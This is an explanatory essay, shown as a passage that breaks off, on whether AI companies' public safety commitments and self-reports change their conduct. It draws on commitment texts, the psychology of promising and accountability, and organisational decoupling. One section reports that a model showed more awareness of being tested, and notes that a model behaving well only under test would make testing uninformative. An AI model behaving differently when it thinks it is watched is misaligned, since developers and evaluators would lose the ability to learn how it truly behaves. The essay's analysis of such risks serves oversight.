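# Do public safety commitments and self-reporting change what AI companies do?

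## What AI companies promise and report, and how that could change their conduct

Companies that build the most capable AI models publicly promise to test their models before release, protect them from theft and misuse, and in some cases withhold a model if it proves too dangerous. They also publish reports on their own conduct. Most of these promises began as voluntary, so their value depends on whether making them changes what a company does.

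In September 2023, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, made one of the earliest detailed promises. Its Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", with stricter ones for more capable models. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how AI developers edit such documents, reprints the central sentence, in which Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale up its models outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures for the level in question. This is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing a model if the required safeguards are not in place. Anthropic narrowed the commitment in February 2026.

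Anthropic could have kept that promise while it was in force without the promise changing what the company did. If the safeguards were always ready in time, Anthropic kept its word without ever pausing, and the promise's effect depends on why they were ready. The policy may have made people work faster, or a company with large business customers might have built the same safeguards on the same schedule anyway.

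### Keeping a promise and being changed by it

A public commitment is an organisation's statement to outsiders of what it will or will not do. A self-report is an organisation's published account of its own conduct, tests or incidents. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) is a typical self-report. Published ahead of an AI summit in Paris, it describes the company's progress on commitments it had made at two earlier summits. Commitments and self-reports overlap, since a company can commit to reporting, and a report often contains new commitments.

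Compliance means that a company's conduct matches its commitment, which an outsider can judge by comparing the two. The effect of a commitment or report is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done without it. To judge effect, an outsider also has to estimate what the company would have done, because that can't be observed.

Counting how many promises companies keep does not show how much those promises changed their conduct. For example, two companies might promise to give independent testers four weeks with every new model before release. The first already allowed four weeks and continues to do so, so it keeps its promise but the promise has no effect. The second had planned to allow one week. After making the promise it allows three, then releases the model early because a rival is about to launch. It has broken its promise, but the testers had two more weeks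 than they would have had without it.

The same example shows how a pledge can look more effective than it is. Suppose only companies that already allow four weeks for testing sign, while those that allow one week don't. Signatories then test for three weeks longer than the others, but the pledge caused none of that difference. This problem is called selection, because the companies that sign are those already willing or able to act. The gap between signatories and others includes both the effect of signing and any gap that would have existed anyway, and a simple comparison cannot separate the two. Comparing a company with its own past avoids this problem, but other things may have changed in the meantime. A developer that tests more in 2025 than in 2023 may be responding to more capable models or better testing methods rather than to anything it signed.

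### The main commitments since 2023

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. The text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised:

- red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to make a model do harm;
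- work towards sharing information about risks with governments and with each other;
- protection for unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy;
- rewards or similar incentives for outsiders who find and report flaws;
- ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and images;
- public reports on what their models can and cannot do;
- research on harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
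- AI systems that help with problems like climate change and cancer.

Eight more companies signed the White House commitments in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Wang, Huang and colleagues also note that the wording changed between the first two rounds. In July 2023, promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than the industry's current frontier. In September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Under the July wording, a company that trailed its competitors could skip red-teaming a model before release without breaking its commitments.

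Companies may sign commitments that match what they already do, so testing after a promise to test is weak evidence on its own that the promise changed their conduct. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), observed that many AI companies already practised red-teaming when they promised it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the business practices of the first seven signatories fitted the commitments better than those of the companies that joined in September. The promises may still have had an effect, since a company that already tests its models may test more widely once it has signed.

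Anthropic's policy, published two months after the first White House round, was a different kind of document and the first frontier safety framework, which is a company's published policy on how it will assess and manage severe risks from its most capable models. OpenAI published its version, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, credit the writer Holden Karnofsky with stating the general form, the "if-then commitment": if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place. X might be the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and Y might be a filter that blocks such requests and stronger protection for the model's weights. Karnofsky argued that people who disagree about how soon such a capability will arrive can still agree on what to do when it does.

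Governments then asked the whole industry for frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one before the next summit, in France. According to AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promised to set thresholds at which risks would be intolerable and to say how they would keep risks below them. In the extreme case, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". They kept the right to change their approach if they explained the change publicly. Four more companies joined later.

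Some signatories had already fulfilled the central promise. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the sixteen signatories, as having released detailed policies beforehand. OpenAI described the Seoul commitments as "aligning with steps we have already taken". OpenAI was therefore almost certain to comply on this point, but the promise cannot have caused it to write a framework it had adopted the year before. At most, the promise made the framework harder to withdraw. The promise did require new work from signatories that had no framework.

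The later edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with safety frameworks by December 2025. Nine stated conditions for halting the release of a model, and eight stated conditions for halting its development. The frameworks differ considerably. For example, those of Nvidia and the Canadian developer Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields of use and do not focus solely on catastrophe. California now requires large developers to publish and follow such a framework, and New York will from January 2027.

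AI companies report on themselves most regularly through system cards, which they publish with a model to describe its tests, limits and safeguards. Under the sixth White House commitment, companies promise a similar report on every significant new public release within scope, covering safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing. Because the promise applies only to public releases, it doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally.

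Companies have made more promises since then. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, among them Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance, as Zhang and colleagues report. They promised to assess safety before release and to test models throughout their lives. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarises it as a four-point plan built around internal controls and independent audits. Ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, have also backed a "Paris call for AI safety and security". They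 agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta had not signed.

### From a statement to a decision

None of these documents, when the companies signed them, carried a fine for breaking it. If they change conduct through pressure from outside, the pressure has to travel some distance:

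1. A company says something checkable.
2. Someone can see whether the company did it.
3. An audience cares.
4. The audience can impose a cost.
5. The cost reaches the people who decide.

Much of what companies have promised is hard to check even in principle. The White House signatories "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", but inspection can't settle whether a team has enough power. Wang and colleagues had to turn the eight commitments into thirty yes-or-no questions of their own before they could score any company. A promise with a deadline is easier to check. Reuters, in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, reported that the Accord's signatories had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, so from 1 January anyone can ask who the auditor is. An if-then promise, however precise it looks, depends on knowing whether its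 condition has been met. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it anticipated, and that a model could clearly approach a threshold while the company remained unsure whether the model had passed it.

Even a clear commitment can be hard for outsiders to verify. They have almost no way to check a statement such as "We limit access to our model weights to staff who need it." Some secrecy is sensible, since a full description of a company's defences would help a thief. The Seoul signatories promised transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. The White House commitments had no monitoring mechanism, as Wang and colleagues point out, and only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish much about their conduct. Self-reports show outsiders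 some of what companies do, but each company chooses what to include.

The audience is everyone who learns of a promise or its breach and can respond. This includes staff, customers, investors, governments, the press and rivals. These groups want different things and can respond in different ways. A bank that buys access to a model may care a great deal about leaked data and hardly at all about a biological-weapons threshold, while a safety researcher at the company may have joined because of that threshold. The researcher can resign, the bank can change supplier and a legislature can pass a law. A company's reputational cost is what it loses because an audience thinks worse of it, apart from fines and damages.

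The company weighs that loss against what it would gain by breaking its word. Say it gains *g* by releasing a model a month early without the promised tests, and loses *r* if its audience finds out, which happens with probability *q*. A company that considers nothing else will keep the promise only if *q* × *r* is greater than *g*. Because *q* and *r* are multiplied, even a furious audience gives the company little reason to keep a promise that nobody can check. Competition also matters, because *g* grows whenever a competitor gets close. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance schemes, argues that rivals can undercut a company's spending on safety, so commitments tend to erode, and that when one laboratory weakens its standards, the others face market incentives to follow.

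Even a large loss to a company may not affect the person whose decision caused it. A manager who decides to ship a product may be judged on this quarter's sales, while the damage appears two years later as difficulty recruiting. Several of the commitments address this problem directly. The Seoul signatories promised to assign roles, responsibilities and resources for carrying out their frameworks. Anthropic's first policy included a promise to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Reuters reports that, under the Accord, each company will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by the end of January 2027.

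Public pressure can work even if no company is punished. Executives who expect an outcry may keep a promise to avoid it, leaving no breach to report and no penalty to measure. An absence of punished companies could therefore mean that the threat of an outcry works or that the public never checks whether companies keep their promises.

### A route that needs no audience

A promise can also change which work a company does first, even if no outsider notices and nobody inside fears bad publicity. Anthropic lists this effect first among the aims of its policy and calls it "an internal forcing function". It meant the policy to make certain safeguards a condition of launching a model. A missing safeguard would then delay the product, so it would get attention. The team that builds the misuse filter could ask for engineers and computing power months ahead, because the model couldn't launch without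 the filter.

A confidential rule of "no launch without the filter" would reorder a company's priorities in the same way as a public one, so if promises worked only by reordering priorities, publishing them would add nothing. Publication may still help by making the rule harder to drop quietly, since employees can quote it to their managers and journalists can quote it to the company, but that effect depends on an audience. Anthropic's newer practice combines internal priorities with public scrutiny. Since February 2026 it has published a roadmap of safety goals that it says are not hard commitments. It will openly grade its own progress on them, and it expects them to push the organisation as the earlier policy did.

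Anthropic also hoped that rivals would copy the policy and that legislators would build on it. If that happens, a promise changes the conduct of companies that never made it. Comparing signatories with non-signatories would then underestimate the pledge's effect, because the non-signatories also behave better than they would have without it. Selection bias works in the opposite direction, making the pledge look more effective than it is.

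## How promising, predicting and reporting affect individuals

Researchers can't randomly assign AI companies to sign a pledge, but psychologists can randomly assign individuals to make a promise, which removes the problem of selection. They have one group predict, promise or report something, leave another group alone, and compare what the two groups do afterwards. If the assignment was truly random and the groups are large, the difference between them is the effect of predicting, promising or reporting. Most of these experiments study small acts, such as flossing, voting or giving blood, and none of the participants was deciding whether to release an AI model. But individuals draft a company's commitments and decide whether to keep them, so it helps to know how much people's own statements affect what they do.

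### Predicting one's own conduct

Even a prediction, which binds nobody and needs no audience, can change what people do. In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman published three experiments in which he asked some people to predict whether they would agree to a request. Later, someone actually made the request, both to them and to people who had made no prediction. One request was to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. Only 4% of those who had made no prediction agreed. Of those who had made one, 48% predicted that they would agree and 31% did. The predictions greatly overstated how often people normally agree, but making them raised the rate of agreement more than half of the way to the predicted level, and Sherman called such errors "self-erasing".

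In the other two experiments, forecasting made people less likely to agree to a request. Two thirds of those who had made no forecast agreed to write an essay defending an opinion they did not hold, and about as many agreed to sing "The Star-Spangled Banner" over the telephone. Most people who made a forecast expected to refuse, and most of the group did refuse. Psychologists now call this the question-behaviour effect, in which asking people to predict or state what they will do changes what they do.

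Spangenberg and Greenwald (1999), in *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy*, collected Sherman's results and the experiments that followed:

| Act | Did it, having made no prediction | Predicted they would | Did it after predicting | People in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing to write the essay | 67% | 29% | 33% | 36 |
| Agreeing to sing by telephone | 68% | 44% | 42% | 52 |
| Volunteering for the charity | 4% | 48% | 31% | 91 |
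| Registering to vote, 1984 | 9% | 71% | 21% | 46 |
| Voting for president, 1984 | 62% | 100% | 87% | 56 |
| Voting in a close Senate race, 1986 | 87% | 100% | 86% | 1,139 |
| Voting in a minor primary | 35% | 83% | 44% | 346 |
| Pledging money to one's old university | 46% | 53% | 46% | 390 |
| Using a health club within a week | 7% | 61% | 14% | 142 |
| Not cheating on a take-home quiz | 29% | 59% | 51% | 81 |

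In nearly every row, people predicted they would behave better than the comparison group did, and in most rows making the prediction moved their behaviour towards it. Several of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, including those for registering to vote and for using the health club within a week. Over six months, though, club members who had made a prediction averaged about ten visits, against five for the others.

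The effect is missing in the two largest studies. Spangenberg and Greenwald had an explanation for each. In the Senate race, 87% of people who made no prediction voted, so a prediction had little room to raise turnout. The university's alumni seem to have felt manipulated by a caller from the institution that wanted their money. Both explanations are plausible, but publication bias could also explain why small studies find large effects and large studies find none. Small studies produce more erratic results, and the striking ones are more likely to be published.

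To combine studies of such different acts, researchers put the results on one scale, called *d*. It is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people within a group vary. A *d* of zero means no difference. Under the usual conversion for an act that people either do or don't do, if 50 in 100 people would have done it unprompted, a *d* of 0.24 means that about 61 in 100 do it after the question.

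That 0.24 is the average across 116 published tests on nearly 55,000 people, reported in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015). It is probably too high, because the smaller tests tended to find larger effects, as one would expect if small tests with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Wood and colleagues estimated that 18 such tests were missing, and adding them lowered the average to 0.15, or about 57 people in 100. Tests that observed behaviour or used official records found effects about as large as those that relied on participants' own reports, so the effect does not come only from people exaggerating their good behaviour.

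Wood and colleagues also found a larger average effect in laboratories (0.38) than in the field (0.17), and among students (0.31) than among other people (0.12). The laboratory effect may be larger partly because participants wanted to please the experimenter, but timing also contributed. Researchers measured behaviour immediately after the question in 91% of laboratory tests but only 4% of field tests, and the effect shrinks over time. The field figure is therefore the better guide to a commitment that someone has to remember months later.

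A year later, Wilding, Conner and colleagues (2016) published a broader review, *The question-behaviour effect*, which included unpublished work and questions about satisfaction and past behaviour. It covered 94 tests and more than 116,000 people, and the average effect was 0.14 on a scale called *g*, which is *d* with a correction for small samples. They also checked each test for six kinds of possible bias, asking for example whether people were assigned to groups at random, whether everyone who started was counted at the end, and whether the researchers had reported all their outcomes. The 27 tests that passed on all six averaged 0.07, which means that asking the question changes the behaviour of about 3 people in 100. The other 67 averaged 0.20.

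Selection can distort results even inside an experiment, because some people who are sent a questionnaire never return it. Researchers can compare everyone assigned to receive the questionnaire with everyone who wasn't, which preserves the random assignment, or they can count only the recipients who returned it. For seven of these studies, Wilding and colleagues found an average effect of 0.08 with the first method and 0.42 with the second. People who return a questionnaire about health screening are presumably more likely to attend screenings anyway. Company pledges raise the same problem, and because companies aren't randomly assigned to make them, researchers can't use the first method to correct for it.

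Psychologists still disagree about why asking people about a behavior can change it. Some think the question brings a person's attitude to mind, which gives that attitude more influence over what they do. Others attribute the effect to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. They think the question reminds people of what they ought to do and of the times they didn't do it, and that doing it now relieves the discomfort. A third group thinks people imagine the act in order to answer, which makes doing it feel more natural later.

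Wood and colleagues checked each explanation against the pattern of results. If discomfort causes the effect, the effect should be larger where falling short would feel worse, but it was not. If imagination causes it, questions that are easier to picture should work better, but they worked slightly worse. The results fit the attitude explanation a little better, but not after Wood and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the tests. These checks are indirect, because the researchers had to rate how uncomfortable participants would probably have felt.

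Some evidence supports the dissonance account. *A Meta-Analytic Synthesis of the Question-Behavior Effect* (Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues, 2016) covered 104 studies and reported some support for all three accounts and for a fourth, in which the question strengthens a person's commitment to a goal. Spangenberg had proposed the dissonance account with Greenwald. Wilding and colleagues describe a newer experiment that also favours it. Among people who received a questionnaire about bowel screening, 97.8% returned their screening kits, against 94.5% in the comparison group. When people were offered £5 to complete the questionnaire, the rate was 94.3%. The dissonance account would explain this because people who are paid to answer can attribute their answers to the payment, and so have less reason to feel bound by them. But Wood and colleagues had found larger effects in studies that paid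 their participants, so the question remains open.

### Promising in front of others

Unlike a prediction, a promise is meant to bind the speaker, and someone else usually hears it. If being heard matters, a statement made to another person should change behaviour more than one made on paper. The two reviews seem to disagree on whether it does. Wood and colleagues found almost the same effect with personal contact (0.22) as without it (0.24). Wilding and colleagues found an effect of 0.23 for questions asked face to face and 0.06 for questions sent by post. Part of the disagreement is probably due to how the reviews classified tests, since Wood and colleagues counted only 12 of their 116 tests as involving personal contact, while Wilding and colleagues counted 42 of 94 as face to face. When Wilding and colleagues compared tests by how much contact participants had with the experimenter, more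 contact made no clear difference.

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard (1955) varied who would see people's initial judgements. Students judged the lengths of lines after learning other people's answers, which the researchers had arranged to be wrong. Some students first recorded their own judgement on a sheet they expected to throw away, a sheet they signed for the experimenter, or a child's erasable pad they wiped clean at once. Students who recorded nothing followed the group into error most often. Using the erasable pad reduced these errors somewhat and writing on paper reduced them more, but signing the paper for the experimenter made little further difference.

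So most of the benefit came without an audience. The experiment differs from a company's promise, however, because the students had to stick to a judgement they had just made, whereas a promise concerns something that still has to be done. Their first judgement was also right, and a person who has committed to a mistaken one may cling to it for the same reasons.

Setting a goal is closer to making a promise. *Unique Effects of Setting Goals on Behavior Change* (Epton, Currie and Armitage, 2017) combined experiments from 141 papers and found that setting a goal had an average effect of 0.34, well above the figure for answering a question. Goals set publicly had larger effects than private ones. This is the most direct support in the literature for the idea that going public helps, but it comes from comparing different studies, and researchers who had participants announce a goal may also have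 chosen more committed participants or followed them more closely.

Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues (2009) found the opposite in *When Intentions Go Public*. They studied students who wanted to become a particular kind of person, such as a lawyer, and who intended to do something towards that aim, such as reading law journals regularly. In three experiments, students did less to act on their intentions when an experimenter had taken notice of those intentions than when the experimenter had ignored them. One experiment followed students for a week, and the other two gave them a chance to work on the spot. The difference appeared among students who cared a great deal about the aim but not among those who cared little. In a fourth experiment, students felt closer to being the person they wanted to be after someone had noticed their intentions.

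Gollwitzer and colleagues concluded that people may work less toward a goal once others recognize them for it. A law student who wants to be seen as a lawyer has less to strive for if someone already sees them as one. These were small experiments with students, and intentions such as "I will read more" were so vague that nobody was going to check them. The lack of checking may be what separates these intentions from the goals that Epton and colleagues reviewed. People have less reason to follow through on an announcement when they get credit immediately and nobody checks later than when the credit depends on the result. Some company pledges bring immediate credit in this way, with a ceremony on the day and no date set for checking.

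### Reporting, and being seen

Writing a report can change a person's behavior before anyone reads it, because the writer has to look at the facts. *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (Harkin, Webb and colleagues, 2016) combined 138 experiments in which researchers prompted one group to track its progress. Those groups came closer to their goals, with an average *d* of 0.40. The effect was larger when people physically recorded their progress, and larger again when they reported the result or made it public. The evidence on tracking is firmer than the evidence on publicity, because experimenters controlled who tracked their progress, while the publicity finding comes from comparisons between studies.

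The best single test of the effect of publicity is an experiment in an American election. Before a largely uncompetitive primary in Michigan in August 2006, Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008), in *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, randomly assigned four groups of 20,000 households to receive different letters and another 100,000 households to receive none. All four letters urged people to do their civic duty, and three added a further message. American states keep public records of who has voted (though not for whom), so the researchers could measure turnout from official lists instead of asking people.

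| What the household received | Turnout |
|---|---|
| No letter | 29.7% |
| An appeal to civic duty | 31.5% |
| The appeal, and notice that researchers would check the records | 32.2% |
| The appeal, the household's own voting record, and a promise to send an update | 34.5% |
| The appeal, the records of the household and its neighbours, and a promise to send all of them an update | 37.8% |

The appeal alone raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points. Adding that the neighbours would find out whether people voted brought the gain to 8.1 points. On the scale used above, that is a *d* of about 0.20, against roughly 0.05 for the appeal. It is also far larger than the average effect of asking people about voting, which Wilding and colleagues put at 0.06 and could not distinguish from zero. Telling people that an unknown researcher would check the records added less than a point to the appeal's effect.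 Telling them that their own household would see the records added more, and telling them that their neighbours would see them added the most.

The biases that weaken the research on questions probably had little effect on this study, because it was very large, the letters were assigned at random, and nobody could drop out. But the pressure had limits. Even when people were told that their neighbours would learn whether they had voted, 62% did not vote. J-PAL's *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States* reports that many households that had received their neighbours' records telephoned to ask for no more letters, and that a historic presidential contest overshadowed the effect of social pressure. This sort of pressure seems to matter most when people have few other reasons to act.

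In the Michigan study, the state recorded who voted and the researchers published the record, so people who had stayed at home could not make that look better. AI companies write their own reports, so the Michigan result supports disclosure by others more strongly than it supports self-reporting.

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews how people are affected by accountability, the expectation that they may have to justify their beliefs or actions to others. Accountability often fails to improve judgement. People who already know what their audience thinks tend to move towards that view, which lets them avoid thinking the matter through. People who make a decision before learning that they will have to explain it tend to defend it and look for reasons why they were right.

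Accountability leads to careful and self-critical thinking only under narrow conditions. People have to know before they form an opinion that they will answer for it, and they should not know the audience's views. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about how they reached the decision than about how it turned out. This last condition matters because someone who expects to be judged on results, and has already made a poor choice, has a motive to persist with it in the hope of rescuing the outcome.

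Whether a system card improves a developer's decision to release a model depends on how early the people making the decision start thinking about the card's readers. If they know from the start that informed outsiders will ask how they decided the model was safe, they have reason to test their own reasoning while they can still change their minds. If they write the account after the launch is settled, Lerner and Tetlock's review suggests that they will produce a good defence of the launch.

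### When the effects are largest

Five conditions favour a strong effect, though the evidence for them is uneven:

- **An easy act.** Wood and colleagues found a medium-sized effect of questions for the very easiest acts and a small one at every other level of difficulty. In the review by Wilding and colleagues, the average was 0.61 for flossing (from only three tests), 0.08 for vaccination and 0.06 for giving blood. Goals are an exception, since people do more when they set themselves hard ones. Wilding and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two: in their reanalysis, difficulty weakened the effect of a question except where failing to act would have been extremely uncomfortable, and there it strengthened it.

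- **An approved act.** Questions raised the rate of healthy acts (0.29 in Wood and colleagues) and of acts that help others (0.19), but did nothing measurable to risky or undesirable ones. People seem readier to add a good act than to drop a bad one. In the review by Wilding and colleagues, questions about unhealthy habits reduced them by so little that it may have been chance. The evidence is therefore thinner for promises to hold back, such as pause commitments. Sherman's refusals and the students who resisted cheating do show that it can happen.

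- **A known audience.** The Michigan voters responded to neighbours much more than to researchers they would never meet. This does not conflict with Lerner and Tetlock's advice that the audience's views should be unknown. Knowing who will look gives a person a reason to behave well, while knowing what they want to hear gives a reason to tell them that.

- **A visible result.** A vote leaves a public record that takes one line to read. Harkin and colleagues' finding on reported and published progress points the same way, and the students in Gollwitzer and colleagues' experiments, who earned recognition with nothing to show for it, did less.

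- **One person responsible.** In almost all of these experiments the person who spoke was the person who later acted or failed to act, and the neighbours' letter listed voters by name. No study here tested this condition by taking it away. Epton and colleagues even found that group goals worked better than individual ones, so sharing a goal need not weaken it, at least when the people who share it also do the work. A company can divide the work much further. One executive signs the commitment, a safety team runs the tests, and somebody else decides on the release two years later, by which time the executive may have left.

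## How a promise becomes conduct inside a company, or fails to

The prospect of shame helps some people keep their promises. Inside a company, shame or embarrassment changes conduct only when someone with the power to decide feels it. In May 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that a clause in the company's exit papers had embarrassed him, and OpenAI dropped the clause.

### The people who promise and the people who act

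The person who makes a promise in a company is seldom the one who carries it out, unlike in most of the experiments on individuals. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026 Altman publicly backed giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. A chief executive can make such a pledge in a single post, but other staff, who have secrets to protect and deadlines to meet, must then decide which systems outsiders may open, whom they may talk to and what they may publish. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. The newsletter thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of Altman's pledge. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Head Topics, 2026) reports that OpenAI answered similar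 criticism by saying that no standards exist yet for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen them.

Splitting the work among teams also makes it harder to say who is responsible for a broken promise than when one person promises to vote and then stays home. If a promised test never happens, the safety team can blame the schedule, the product team can say that nobody asked it to wait, and both may be right.

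The person who makes a promise may also leave before it falls due. OpenAI set up a Preparedness team in 2023 to track catastrophic risks from its models. In July 2024 it moved the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, to other work. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down. By then OpenAI had divided the team's work among several groups and handed governance to a committee, the Safety Advisory Group, whose leadership rotates every year. OpenAI said the rotation balances continuity with fresh perspectives. A committee outlasts its members, but someone who chairs it for one year will probably no longer be in that role when a two-year promise falls due.

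A safety promise is also harder to keep because the people responsible for it seldom control money or computing power. They have to request both from executives who supply the product teams as well.

Companies have some advantages over individuals in keeping promises. A company can guard against forgetting a promise by putting it on a launch checklist and paying someone to remember it. It can also give one department the power to stop another, whereas a person resisting temptation has to rely mostly on self-control.

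### Decoupling

Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for the gap between an organisation's public policies and its daily work. John Meyer and Brian Rowan set out the idea in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt offices, plans and procedures because outsiders expect them, even when they do little for the work itself. A school or hospital with the expected structures looks legitimate, which brings funding and protects it from criticism, whether or not the structures help students learn or patients recover.

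But following every expected procedure would often get in the way of the work, and different outsiders may expect incompatible things. Managers therefore keep the formal structures but let daily work proceed without always following them. They also avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap, and everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith. This can happen without anyone lying, since a policy team can write a sincere safety framework while engineers who have never read it keep shipping products on the old schedule.

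Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell extended the idea in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). To "policy-practice decoupling", in which an organisation adopts a rule but does not carry it out, they added "means-ends decoupling", in which staff carry out the rule but their work has little connection with its purpose. They argued that this second kind was becoming more common. Funders and regulators increasingly ask for proof that an organisation follows its policies, and staff respond by doing what is easiest to prove. The organisation then acquires more procedures and more people to run them, and may have fewer resources left for its main job.

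A developer that promises to test its AI model for biological-weapons risk and skips the test has decoupled policy from practice. But a developer can also run every promised test and still not learn whether its model is dangerous. Anthropic has described this second problem. Its models now pass most of the biological tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. A long trial it supported in a working laboratory also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway. Another company could treat an unclear result as permission to release its model and still truthfully say that it had run the tests.

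Models that can tell when they are being tested make this worse. According to system card extracts in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its developer can keep a testing promise in full and still learn little about how the model will behave in use. An inspector who checks only that the tests took place would catch policy-practice decoupling but would miss this difference in the model's behaviour.

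### Tying a promise to a launch

Five arrangements help keep a company's daily work consistent with its safety promises: a named owner, a budget, a release condition, a record, and a way for staff to object. Nobody has tested them in an experiment at an AI company, so the case for them rests on how companies make decisions and on a few episodes.

The owner of a promise is the person colleagues can ask why the work isn't done. The title does little by itself, because an owner who cannot delay a launch can only object to it. Safety leaders have often changed jobs, so an owner's successor also needs to take on the promise.

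The budget matters because a safeguard competes for engineers with everything else the company wants to build. OpenAI promised in 2023 to protect its unreleased model weights. In August 2026, after a summer of security incidents, the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one source for the Indian Express article *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. A transfer of that size takes engineers away from other work, so it is better evidence of a change in priorities than a new policy document would be. The transfer came three years after the promise but within weeks of the incidents, which suggests that the incidents did more to prompt it.

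When a company sets a condition for releasing a model, a safety team that wants two more weeks no longer has to convince the launch team to wait. The launch team has to convince somebody to waive the condition instead. This arrangement is weakest where people must judge whether the condition applies. If stricter safeguards are necessary only above some level of capability, people in a hurry have a reason to conclude that the model falls just below it.

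A record is a dated account of who decided what, and on what evidence. Lerner and Tetlock's review suggests starting one before anyone has made up their mind. Anthropic found that preparing a report on its safeguards in May 2025 improved its understanding of the risks. It now aims to keep central records of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. Employees may write less candidly if they know their employer searches the records for staff misconduct.

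A way to object lets someone who sees a skipped step report it to a person other than the manager who skipped it. This matters most when the other four arrangements have failed, because staff may then be the only people who know the step was skipped.

A release condition is weak on its own. If a company sets one but does not fund the safeguard it requires, the safeguard will not be ready by the launch date, and executives will have to delay the product or waive the condition.

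### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's third AI Safety Level, ASL-3, includes a standard for releasing models that is mainly meant to keep people with modest resources and expertise from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. To meet it, Anthropic built classifiers, separate programs that check what users send and what the model writes, and block dangerous content. Anthropic turned on the ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it had not established that the model needed them.

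In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy had worked as the "internal forcing function" the company had hoped for and had given it an incentive to develop stronger safeguards. This self-assessment appeared in the announcement of a new version of the policy that no longer contained the pause commitment, and the company had an interest in showing that the earlier versions had done some good.

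The claim is still plausible because the policy contained a release condition that specified ASL-3 in some detail, and Anthropic did the required work. The uncertainty about the model's abilities also counts in Anthropic's favour, because a company looking for an excuse could have said that nobody had shown the model to be over the threshold.

Other explanations fit the same events. Many people joined Anthropic because they worry about catastrophic misuse, and they might have built the classifiers without a policy. Business customers may prefer a supplier whose model will not help a terrorist. Some other AI companies have since adopted similar classifiers. Anthropic counts this as a sign of its policy's influence, but any developer with models this capable might have seen the need for them anyway.

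Anthropic also says that it could put ASL-3 in place at "reasonable costs" to its operations, so we learn little from the episode about what the company would do if a safeguard meant losing a large part of its revenue. Planning documents could help separate the explanations, for instance by showing that managers moved engineers to the classifiers, or delayed a launch, because the policy required it. A comparison with a danger that Anthropic's staff took equally seriously but its policy did not cover could also help.

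### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised to give the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

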